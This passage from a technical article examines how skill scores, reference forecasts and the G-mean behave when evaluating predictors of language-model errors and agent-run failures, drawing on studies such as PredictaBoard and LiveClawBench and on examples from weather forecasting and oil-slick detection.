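| 10%, 30%, 50% (calibrated) | 0.142 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5%, 30%, 80% | 0.153 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5%, 30%, 95% | 0.164 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

The last assessor does worse than the base rate on the Brier score but has a clearly positive Winkler's score. It overestimates the risk of the riskiest group, and Winkler's score divides the resulting loss by 0.64 instead of 0.16. A Winkler's score of 0.15 in PredictaBoard therefore does not imply a BSS of 0.15.

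### Most assessors barely beat the base rate

On new MMLU-Pro questions, most of the 492 pairs were only slightly better or worse than a constant or random forecast. A few did noticeably better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. No text representation was consistently best. XGBoost had lower Winkler's scores than logistic regression, which Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute to poor calibration.

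An AUROC of 0.7 is compatible with a skill score of 0.15. The calibrated assessor in the three-group example has an AUROC of 0.71, yet its squared error is only 11% lower than that of always predicting the base rate.

Judging by the benchmark's main measure, these assessors would also be of little help to a cautious operator. The most accurate model, a version of GPT-4o, answered about 75% of questions correctly. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs could accept many questions. The share accepted fell drastically at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit.

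The assessors did worse still on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration. This was expected, because Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) had already found in *100 instances is all you need* that the predictive power of such assessors fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

All the higher scores came from assessors of accurate models. No assessor of a model with low accuracy had a Winkler's score above 0. The OpenAI embeddings, the richest representation of the text, gave higher scores than simple word sequences for accurate models but much lower scores for inaccurate ones. The researchers conclude that the assessors of weak models were fitting noise in the training data, and that these models are inherently hard to predict.

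That is plausible for a model that mostly guesses. If it chooses at random among ten options, it has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, and no one can predict from the text which guesses will be correct.

### Why a perfect forecaster can score far below 1

*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) points out that even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event will usually have a Brier score above 0. The guessing model is an extreme case of this. If a question has a 30% risk of error, the best forecast is 0.3, which leaves an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The expected squared error of the best forecast is 0 only when the risk is 0% or 100%.

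A forecaster who knows every true risk *q* therefore expects a Brier score equal to the average of *q*(1 − *q*). In a large sample, the BSS of this forecaster is

$$\text{BSS}_{\text{ceiling}} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } q(1-q)}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \frac{\text{variance of } q}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Hoessly simulated such forecasters. When the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the median Brier score was 0.167, a BSS of 0.33. When the risks clustered around 0.5 (a Beta(2,2) distribution), the median was 0.2, a BSS of 0.20. Adding random errors of up to 0.2 to the evenly spread forecasts raised the Brier score only to 0.179, which lowered the BSS from 0.33 to 0.28. In this simulation, narrowing the spread of the true risks lowered the BSS more than moderate errors in estimating them did.

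The ceiling on the BSS can be very low when errors are rare, but it depends on how concentrated the errors are in particular questions, not on the base rate alone. Suppose half of all questions have a 2% risk of error and the other half an 8% risk. The base rate is 5%, and the variance of the risks is 0.03² = 0.0009. Even a forecaster who knows every question's exact risk has a BSS of only 0.0009/0.0475, or about 0.02. If the 5% error rate instead came entirely from questions that the model always fails, the ceiling would be 1.

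The score also varies by chance. In Hoessly's simulation, with evenly spread risks and 300 cases, 95% of the perfect forecaster's Brier scores fell between 0.144 and 0.19, which corresponds to a BSS of roughly 0.24 to 0.42.

A language model that always gives the same answer to a question is either right or wrong on it, so its "true" risk here means the error rate among questions the assessor cannot tell apart. More information can therefore raise the highest score an assessor can reach. The probe that reached a BSS of 0.59 on TriviaQA reads the model's internal state after the model has reasoned about the question, whereas PredictaBoard's assessors see only the question. The two studies used different models and questions, so the gap between their results cannot be attributed to information alone. The gap is still a reason to doubt that PredictaBoard's low scores reflect a fixed limit on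 how predictable language models are.

Even the probe had trouble separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question. When Qwen answered a question several times with mixed results, the probe's AUROC was only 0.65. According to Xi and colleagues, the probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer correctly.

### When a skill score rewards dishonest forecasts

A score should give forecasters no reason to state probabilities they don't believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if stating their true belief gives a forecaster a better expected score than stating anything else. The Brier score has this property. If the forecaster believes the risk is *q* but states *p*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

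Dividing a proper score by the score of a reference forecast can make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, and they credit Murphy with showing in 1973 how forecasters could exploit the BSS. The problem comes from taking the base rate from the scored outcomes, a practice Clayton criticised in Gilbert's measure. The denominator, π(1 − π), then varies from sample to sample.

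Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with an independent 5% risk of error, and the forecaster knows this. If two errors occur, the denominator of the BSS is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. If eight occur, it is 0.0736. The same squared error therefore lowers the BSS almost four times as much when there are two errors as when there are eight, so forecasting a risk somewhat below 5% gives a higher expected BSS. The best forecast is about 4.0%, leaving aside the 0.6% chance of no errors, when the BSS is undefined.

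The incentive is weak, since shading the forecast in this way gains only about 0.003 in expected BSS. It also shrinks as the test grows, and with 1,000 questions the best forecast is 4.9%. Murphy likewise found that the BSS becomes proper in the limit of many forecasts. The problem depends more on the number of errors than on the number of questions, so it is most likely to matter for rare errors and small tests, particularly if developers tune an assessor to maximise its average BSS over many such tests.

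On a single set of results, the BSS and the Brier score rank assessors in the same order because the BSS has the same denominator for every assessor.

A simple remedy is to take the base rate from other data, such as the questions used for training. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the denominator π(1 − π) is then a constant, so the BSS is as proper as the Brier score. Winkler's score is strictly proper if the base rate is fixed in advance. The expected improvement on a question is (*q* − π)² − (*p* − *q*)², which is positive only if the forecast *p* is closer than the base rate π to the true probability *q*. A forecast on the opposite side of the base rate from *q* is always farther from *q* than the base rate is, so a forecaster cannot gain by crossing the base rate to get a more favourable divisor.

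Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a score that averages a separate loss for each forecast cannot be both proper and equitable. An equitable score gives every constant forecast the same value, since none of them involves any skill. The Brier score is proper, so it penalises a constant forecast for its distance from the base rate. When the base rate is 5%, a constant forecast of 10% has a BSS of −0.05, although it is as informative about individual questions as a constant forecast of 5%. A negative BSS therefore does not prove that an assessor has learned nothing. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe had a little resolution, but its poor calibration outweighed it.

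### Models that rate their own answers

Asking a language model how confident it is requires no separate assessor. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence has a BSS of 0.05 on TriviaQA, −0.67 on NQ-open, −1.20 on EntityQuestions and −6.94 on SimpleQA-Verified, calculated from the figures of Xi and colleagues. Qwen was wrong on most questions in the last three sets but usually stated high confidence. After the researchers trained the model to state the probe's estimates instead, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar question sets fell from 0.54 to 0.11.

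Other self-ratings may also predict a model's failures better than its confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, ability and the effort required. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence. On the standard tasks, using the best single rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open-source ones.

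Bhattacharyya and colleagues used McFadden's pseudo-R² to measure how much each rating added to confidence. This measure has the same form as the BSS but uses logarithmic loss instead of squared error. The effort rating raised pseudo-R² by up to 0.14 on hard tasks, a modest gain about the size of the best scores in PredictaBoard.

Neither study lists the BSS or the G-mean among its measures. Studies that use the name "Brier skill score" do not always define it the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests forecasts of real-world events, defines it relative to the base rate. *FutureSim* (2026), another test of event forecasting, assigns a score of 0 to a model that abstains, so a positive score does not show that the model beat the base rate.

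Readers can often calculate the missing BSS from the Brier score and the model's error rate on the same questions, but these two numbers are not enough to determine the G-mean.

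## Agent failures on easy and hard tasks: the choice of reference forecast

A BSS calculated from one overall error rate compares a predictor with a forecast that gives every task the same probability of failure. This reference is easy to beat when some tasks are much harder than others, because a predictor only has to give the hard ones a higher probability.

This matters for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. A failing agent can use a lot of computation before anyone notices. Researchers have therefore built monitors that predict during a run (one attempt at a task) whether it will fail. They often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

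Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, investigated how much of a predictor's performance comes from recognising hard tasks and how much from recognising runs that are going wrong. In their opening example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk. Its AUROC over the 20 runs is 0.90, although it uses no information about individual runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, since all ten runs get the same estimate.

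This predictor's BSS likewise depends on the reference forecast. Its Brier score is 0.09, so its BSS is 0.64 if the reference is the overall failure rate of 50%, and 0 if it is each task's own failure rate.

### What remains when the task is fixed

To separate the two kinds of information, the researchers used collections of runs in which the same agents attempted the same tasks several times. They trained predictors on features of the first few turns of a run, such as message lengths, error words and repetition. They then calculated a pooled AUROC, which compares every failed run with every successful one, and a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model.

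| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Pooled AUROC using only past failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, after 5 turns | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| SWE-rebench, after 2 to 20 turns | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.97 |
| LiveClawBench, partial runs | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.99 (median over models) |

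The last column shows a predictor that uses only the model's failure rate on each task. Its pooled AUROC is well above the monitors', but its within-task AUROC must be 0.5 because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

Pooled AUROC hides this because it is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here *w* is the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. Such pairs are very rare when there are thousands of tasks and a few attempts at each. In the study's main collections, *w* never exceeded 0.07%.

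Monitors by other researchers had the same weakness. One called EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, when it could only be judging the task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.5 at that point and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Linear probes on the internal activations of two other models did little better, averaging about 0.51. The test on one of those models could only have detected an AUROC of roughly 0.55 or higher, so a weaker signal may still exist.

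Failures become easier to predict as a run goes on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Weaker models' failures were also easier to predict. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to monitor capable agents.

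Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding which ones to attempt. The researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of two million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use led to 162 solved tasks, compared with 53 when taking the tasks in turn. In another replay, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs after five turns did not help. In simulations, stopping runs was worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

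### Two skill scores for the same forecasts

For LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also give Brier scores for three forecasts of whether a run will fail. One forecast uses only the results of the model's other runs of the same task, another uses only the current run, and the third uses both. The skill scores below are calculated from these Brier scores and the overall failure rate of 58.2%.

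| Information used | BS | BSS against the overall failure rate | BSS against task history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task history | 0.103 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Current run | 0.211 | 0.13 | −1.05 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.58 | about 0 |

With the overall failure rate as the reference forecast, the forecast that uses both task history and the current run has a very good BSS of 0.58. Almost all of this skill comes from task history, since adding the current run changes the Brier score by only 0.0007. Adding the current run raises pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, so it improves the ranking a little but hardly improves the probabilities.

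A simpler case shows where the difference between the two skill scores comes from. Suppose half of all tasks fail 5% of the time and the other half 45%. The overall base rate is 25%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A forecaster who knows only which half a task belongs to, and forecasts 5% or 45% accordingly, has an average Brier score of (0.0475 + 0.2475)/2 = 0.1475. Therefore

$$\text{BSS}_{\text{overall}} = 1 - \frac{0.1475}{0.1875} = 0.21, \qquad \text{BSS}_{\text{group}} = 1 - \frac{0.1475}{0.1475} = 0$$

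The same effect can inflate the G-mean. With a threshold between 5% and 45%, this forecaster flags every run of the hard tasks and no others. Sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.63 and the G-mean is 0.75. Within each half, the G-mean is 0 because the forecaster flags either every run or none.

An identity connects the two skill scores. Let *D* be the BSS, against the overall base rate, of a forecast that knows only the group rates. It equals the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups, here 0.21. For any predictor,

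$$1 - \text{BSS}_{\text{overall}} = (1 - D)(1 - \text{BSS}_{\text{group}})$$

If a predictor for these tasks has a BSS of 0.30 against the overall base rate, its BSS against the group rates is 1 − 0.70/0.787, or about 0.11. A reader who knows each group's failure rate can make this correction without seeing the forecasts.

### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Meteorologists met this problem when they combined forecasts from places with different climates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates it with an imaginary planet that has two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from each island's usual range of temperatures. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

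If both islands have the same climate, the BSS is zero, as it should be. Suppose instead that the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on one island and one standard deviation below zero on the other. The event then occurs on 84% of days on the warmer island and 16% on the colder one. The forecasts are still random draws, but their BSS against the combined base rate of 50% is about 0.46.

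The same thing happens with real forecasts. Hamill and Juras evaluated 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States using the equitable threat score, which has the same formula as Gilbert's chance-corrected measure of 1884. The score was about 0.42 when they put the whole country into one table, and about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups by how often heavy rain occurred and averaged the groups' scores.

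They suggest two ways to correct the BSS. One keeps a single ratio but gives each group its own base rate in the reference, as in the calculations above. The other calculates a BSS for each group and averages the results. They also recommend checking that a forecast that uses only the base rates has zero skill, which would suit any test of error predictors.

Medical researchers have made a similar correction to AUROC by matching cases. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) estimates each patient's risk from earlier hospital notes, then compares X-rays with and without a given finding only between patients of nearly equal risk. With this matching, an X-ray model's AUROC for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 0.879 to 0.722. Some of the fall may instead occur because high-risk patients without the condition have X-rays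 that are harder to read.

### Mixing rare and common errors

The two corrections can rank forecasters differently. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% for all the others. A second gives 5% for every rare event but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. The table adds a third forecaster, who knows only the two base rates, and all the skill scores are calculated from the example.

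| Forecaster | BS | BSS, overall base rate | BSS, group base rates | Average of the two groups' BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.149 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on the rare half | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on the 50% half | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Perfect forecasts for the half of the questions where failures are rare raise the BSS against group rates to only 0.16, because this version of the BSS weights each group by its uncertainty, π(1 − π). That half has an uncertainty of 0.0475 and the other half 0.25, so the half with rare failures gets 16% of the weight. Averaging the two groups' skill scores gives each half equal weight and reverses the ranking.

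Paleka and colleagues conclude that no amount of skill at forecasting very rare events can make up for being unable to tell events with a 40% chance from events with a 60% chance. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, that holds only for events rarer than about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the Brier score by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while perfect forecasts of the 5% events improve it by 0.0475. The second forecaster's improvement is much larger than that, comparable to sorting the questions into those with an 18% chance and those with an 82% chance.

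Someone who cares equally about every error has reason to give the rare half little weight, since on average it contains 2.5 of the 27.5 events. Equal weights make more sense if the rare half matters for its own sake, for example because its errors are the dangerous ones. But equal weights also make the result less stable, because a group with very few errors has a small denominator and can have an extreme BSS. Hamill and Juras warn that such outliers may distort their average.

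### What a score of zero means

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, notes that the reference can be either a simple benchmark or a competing forecasting system. For error predictors there are at least five practical choices, and a BSS of zero means something different for each:

| Reference forecast | With a BSS of 0, the predictor is as good as |
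|---|---|
| Base rate of the test data | knowing in advance how many errors the test will contain, but not where |
| Base rate of the training data | assuming that errors will be as common as before |
| Group base rates | knowing how often each kind of task fails |
| The model's stated confidence | asking the model |
| An earlier predictor | keeping the present system |

The choice of reference forecast also affects Murphy's decomposition. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the decomposition can use references other than the base rate.

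**The base rate of the test data** is the hardest constant forecast to beat, but as Clayton objected to Gilbert, nobody could have known it in advance. Hamill and Juras point out that using it as the reference understates skill most in small samples, where each outcome strongly affects the rate.

The effect can be very large for group rates. On LiveClawBench, each model attempted each task three times. Suppose one of the three runs failed. Using the failure rate over all three runs, 1/3, as the forecast for each run gives squared errors that add up to 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 0.67. Forecasting each run from the other two gives the failed run a risk of 0 and each successful run a risk of 1/2, so the squared errors add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, more than twice as much.

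The three runs included both a success and a failure for 500 of the 2,278 combinations of model and task, so the failure rates calculated with hindsight from those runs have a Brier score of about 0.049. The history-based forecast the researchers tested scored 0.103. A monitor with a Brier score of 0.08 would have a Brier skill score of 0.22 relative to the history-based forecast but about −0.6 relative to the hindsight rates.

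In 2004 the climate scientist Simon Mason raised a broader objection to using the base rate as a reference. As Jolliffe and Stephenson summarise it, some forecasts with skill get negative scores, as do some without. Mason proposed a reference that changes with the forecasts being scored. Jolliffe and Stephenson reply that a positive score then no longer implies skill, and suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast. For the Brier score, that is a constant forecast, so their argument supports keeping the base rate, provided it was available when the forecasts were made.

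**The base rate of the training data** meets that condition, but it can be too easy to beat when error rates change. Suppose a model failed 20% of its tasks last year and an update reduces this to 5%. After the update, forecasting 20% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.0475 + 0.15² = 0.07. A predictor that forecasts 5% for every task has a BSS of 0.32 against that reference, even though it does not distinguish between tasks.

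**Group base rates** depend on how finely the tasks are divided. On LiveClawBench, a task's difficulty level and subject area, which are known before any run, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.83. Failure rates for individual tasks are a stronger reference, but they require earlier attempts at the same tasks. The reference should be as detailed as the operator's knowledge would be without the predictor.

**The model's stated confidence** is a natural reference forecast because it needs no additional system, but it can be extremely poor. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained did worse than the base rate, with a BSS of −0.25, but its BSS would be about 0.84 if the reference were Qwen's own stated confidence.

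**An earlier predictor** is the right reference for deciding whether to replace it, but beating it does not show that the new predictor is good. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested forecasts of real events from a prediction market. A larger Qwen model had a Brier score of 0.210 and a smaller one 0.234, which gives the larger model a BSS of 0.10 relative to the smaller. Forecasting the test data's base rate for every event gives a Brier score of 0.216. The larger model's BSS relative to that forecast is only 0.03, and the difference was not statistically significant.

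Four Claude models in the same study had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, which correspond to a BSS of 0.11 to 0.15. The questions covered nine subject areas and the reference was a single base rate, so some of this skill may come from knowing that certain kinds of events are rare.

Li and colleagues compared models by their average difference in squared error on the same questions, without dividing by a reference score. Wheatcroft recommends using such differences because the ratio in a skill score is biased in small samples. In an example with point forecasts, two equally good systems have an expected skill score of 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2), which is −0.11 for *N* = 20 forecasts.

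### One minus the Brier score

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use no reference forecast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents based on 15 models, using general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Their predictability score is one minus the Brier score of these confidence ratings, so a perfect score is 1. It makes up a third of their overall reliability score.

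This is equivalent to a skill score whose reference forecast has a Brier score of 1. Only a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong does that badly. A score of zero therefore means being as bad as possible, and even a forecast that contains no information about individual tasks scores well:

| Failure rate | 1 − BS for a constant forecast at that rate | BSS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
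| 20% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0 |

The predictability metric depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent gives its average success rate as its confidence on every task, and its failure rate falls from 40% to 5%, its predictability rises from 0.76 to 0.95 and its overall reliability by 0.06, even though it is no better at recognising which tasks it has failed. The study also reports calibration and AUROC separately, which helps to expose such cases. On the general assistant tasks, calibration had improved in recent models but AUROC had not.

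The same dependence complicates one of their comparisons. When they removed customer service tasks with faulty answer keys, accuracy rose and predictability improved more than any other part of reliability. They attribute this to agents no longer being penalized for justified confidence. That probably explains part of the improvement, but higher accuracy would also have raised the score of an agent that stated its average success rate for every task.

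Anyone who knows an agent's failure rate π on the same tasks can convert the published score *P* into a skill score:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{1-P}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

An agent that scores 0.94 with a failure rate of 5% has a BSS of −0.26, while one that scores 0.85 with a failure rate of 50% has a BSS of 0.40.

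## Oil slicks in radar images: where the G-mean came from

The G-mean needs no reference forecast, because it depends only on how often a classifier labels each class correctly. It entered machine learning through Kubat, Holte and Matwin's work on training classifiers to find oil slicks in satellite radar images. Their 1997 paper, *Learning When Negative Examples Abound*, described the difficulty that slicks were rare. One of their data sets had 21 positive examples (slicks) and 350 negative ones, so a classifier that never reported a slick would have been right 94% of the time.

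Kubat and colleagues knew of several alternatives to accuracy, including the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and measures based on precision and recall. They chose the geometric mean of sensitivity (accuracy on positives) and specificity (accuracy on negatives) because it is high only when both are high and the difference between them is small. This suited their customer's requirements, though they offered no proof that the G-mean was the best choice. They expected most of their ideas to work with other criteria too.

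Later work on imbalanced data, such as *Index of Balanced Accuracy* by García, Mollineda and Sánchez, credits the G-mean to Kubat. The oil slick data are also still used in teaching. In an exercise by mlr-org (2025), which develops machine-learning software, students choose a suitable measure for a version with 937 patches from nine satellite images.

### The effect of more negatives

Kubat and colleagues argued that ordinary learning algorithms did badly when negatives were plentiful because the two classes overlap. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new case the label of the most similar training case. Where the classes overlap, that training case is more likely to be negative as negatives are added. C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, divides the data into regions and labels each with its majority class, so mixed regions tend to be labelled negative.

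They first tested this on artificial data with two overlapping clouds of points. They kept 50 positives in the training set and raised the number of negatives from 50 to 800. C4.5's G-mean fell from about 70% to less than 40%.

Their own algorithm, SHRINK, labels a mixed region positive even if most of the examples in it are negative. For each attribute, it starts with the smallest interval that contains every positive example. It then trims the interval from either end, one value at a time, and keeps the version with the highest G-mean. SHRINK discards attributes whose best G-mean is below 0.5 and combines the rest in a vote weighted toward intervals that make fewer errors. On the artificial data, its G-mean stayed slightly above 75%.

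The table gives the results on real data, with the fewest and the most negatives in each case. The sleep data come from two recordings, and the task is to recognise REM sleep.

| Data | Positives | Negatives | C4.5, G-mean (%) | Nearest neighbour, G-mean (%) | SHRINK, G-mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil slicks I | 21 | 140 → 350 | 66.5 → 48.2 | 40.0 → 27.6 | 66.9 → 67.5 |
| Oil slicks II | 24 | 160 → 400 | 83.9 → 80.5 | 55.9 → 44.8 | 75.8 → 73.8 |
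| Sleep, KR | 150 | 150 → 750 | 81.0 → 72.0 | 76.3 → 67.8 | 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Sleep, BR | 140 | 140 → 700 | 84.5 → 78.4 | 84.5 → 78.9 | 69.7 → 73.1 |
| Euthyroid | 240 | 480 → 2,400 | 94.3 → 88.2 | 71.5 → 60.8 | 71.7 → 74.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 120 | 360 → 2,280 | 95.7 → 93.6 | 93.1 → 88.9 | 93.5 → 95.0 |

With all the negatives included, SHRINK beat nearest neighbour on five of the six data sets but C4.5 on only three. It lost to C4.5 on the second set of oil slicks, one of the sleep recordings and, by 14 points, the euthyroid data. Kubat and colleagues acknowledge that SHRINK can find only one region of positives and has no advantage when the classes don't overlap.

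The evidence from the slicks themselves is weak. C4.5 lost 18 points on the first set and only 3 on the second, although the two sets were of similar size and had the same ratio of negatives to positives. Detecting one more or one fewer slick changes sensitivity by 4 or 5 points. SHRINK also had an advantage because it selected its intervals using the same measure on which it was later scored.

A control experiment gives a better reason for choosing the G-mean. When Kubat and colleagues had SHRINK maximise accuracy instead, it labelled everything negative whenever negatives outnumbered positives by more than three to one, and on some data sets at lower ratios. When the classes overlap and positives are scarce, few intervals contain more positives than negatives, so labelling an interval positive rarely improves accuracy. For the same reason, always forecasting "no tornado" was more accurate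 than Finley's forecasts.

### What the product rewards

The G-mean (*G*) does not depend directly on the base rate. If the test data contain ten times as many negatives and the classifier still labels the same share of them correctly, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and so does *G*. C4.5's score fell because the extra negatives were also in its training data and changed the tree, which changed its sensitivity and specificity.

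Swapping the two classes can change F1 but not *G*, because it only exchanges sensitivity and specificity.

An identity makes the reason that Kubat and colleagues gave exact. With *A* for balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of the two rates,

$$G^2 = A^2 - \left(\frac{\text{sensitivity} - \text{specificity}}{2}\right)^2$$

The G-mean equals balanced accuracy when the two rates are equal, and falls further below it as the difference between the rates grows. The G-mean is never lower than the smaller rate. The last two rows of the table below come from an example by García and colleagues.

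| Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | G-mean | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.55 |
| 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.745 | 0.742 | 0.68 |

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 both for a classifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and for one with rates of 0.5 and 0.5, while the G-mean and the smaller of the two rates are both higher for the second. However, the smaller rate doesn't change when only the other rate improves. If one rate stays at 0.5 and the other rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the smaller rate is still 0.5, but the G-mean rises from 0.50 to 0.70.

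In the last two rows, different classifiers have the best balanced accuracy and the best G-mean. This can happen even when the classes are the same size, which makes accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. In *Instance Selection Improves Geometric Mean Accuracy*, Kuncheva, Arnaiz-González and colleagues (2018) prove with a counterexample that the most accurate classifier need not have the highest G-mean in that case. They also prove that giving the classes equal weight in training does not guarantee the best G-mean.

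The G-mean treats sensitivity and specificity equally, which is a drawback when one class matters more. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.68 has the same G-mean as one with the rates reversed, although the first finds more of the positives. García and colleagues propose multiplying *G*² by 1 + α(sensitivity − specificity), with α chosen by the user. With α = 0.1, the classifier with a sensitivity of 0.81 scores highest. With α = 0.5, one with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of only 0.55 scores higher, so α has to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

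Their tests on real data include a difficult choice of this kind. On a data set about types of glass, with nearly 12 negatives per positive, a decision tree had a sensitivity of 0.353 and a specificity of 0.963, and a naive Bayes classifier had 0.753 and 0.444. Their G-means were almost the same, 0.583 and 0.578. García and colleagues call the tree useless because it misses most of the positives. That seems too harsh, because about 45% of the cases it flags are positive. For naive Bayes the figure is about 10%, since it flags more than half of the negatives. Which is better depends on how much work it takes to check a flagged case.

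### When one rate is zero

In *Visual-Based Analysis of Classification Measures with Applications to Imbalanced Data* (2017), Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues compared 22 measures on properties they thought desirable for imbalanced data. One was that a classifier should get the lowest possible score if it recognises no examples of one of the classes. The G-mean has this property, but balanced accuracy does not, because a classifier that flags nothing scores 0.5. Only the G-mean and one other measure had all nine pass-or-fail properties.

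The condition is reasonable for choosing a classifier, but it discards information. A classifier that flags nothing and one that flags only negatives both have a G-mean of 0, although the second also wastes its user's time. If the second flags a tenth of the negatives, its balanced accuracy is 0.45, which is correctly below the 0.5 of the classifier that flags nothing.

Zeros also cause problems when researchers average G-means over small test sets. Kubat and colleagues divided the first set of slicks into seven parts and tested on each part in turn, so a part held three slicks on average. Suppose that each part holds exactly three, and that a classifier finds 7 of the 21 slicks without any false alarms. Its overall G-mean is √(1/3), or 0.58. If it finds one slick in each part, the average of the seven G-means is also 0.58. But if it finds all three in two of the parts, one in another and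 none in the remaining four, the average is only 0.37. Kubat and colleagues do not say whether their figures are averages of this kind. Adding up the counts from all the parts before calculating *G* avoids this problem, as well as the undefined values that Brzezinski and colleagues warn can arise when a part contains no examples of one class.

### Equal G-means in ROC space

ROC space is a square with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier flags, on the horizontal axis. A perfect classifier is at the top left corner. A classifier that labels at random is on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, because it flags positives and negatives at the same rate.

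If *x* is the horizontal position and *y* the vertical one, all points with the same G-mean lie on the curve

$$y = \frac{G^2}{1-x}$$

This curve is part of a hyperbola and gets steeper towards the right. Points with the same balanced accuracy, or the same Youden's J, lie on a straight line parallel to the diagonal. Along such a line, sensitivity rises by one percentage point for each percentage point of specificity lost.

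The slope of the G-mean curve is sensitivity divided by specificity, so the trade-off between the two rates depends on their current values. With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.9, gaining one point of sensitivity makes up for losing about three points of specificity. The G-mean depends on the proportional change in each rate, so doubling sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.2 compensates for halving specificity from 0.9 to 0.45.

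The curves also cross the diagonal, so different kinds of random guessing have different G-means. A guesser that flags a share *q* of all cases at random has a sensitivity of *q* and a specificity of 1 − *q*, so its G-mean is √(*q*(1 − *q*)). That is 0.22 for flagging 5% of cases and 0.5 for flagging half. The pairs 0.9/0.1 and 0.5/0.5 are both guessing and both have a J of 0. Their G-means differ only because the second pair splits its guesses evenly between flagging and not flagging.

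*The Dutch Draw* proposes, as a baseline for any measure, the best expected score from labelling randomly chosen cases positive. For many measures, that score comes from giving all or nearly all cases the same label, but for the G-mean it comes from labelling half of them positive, which scores about 0.5.

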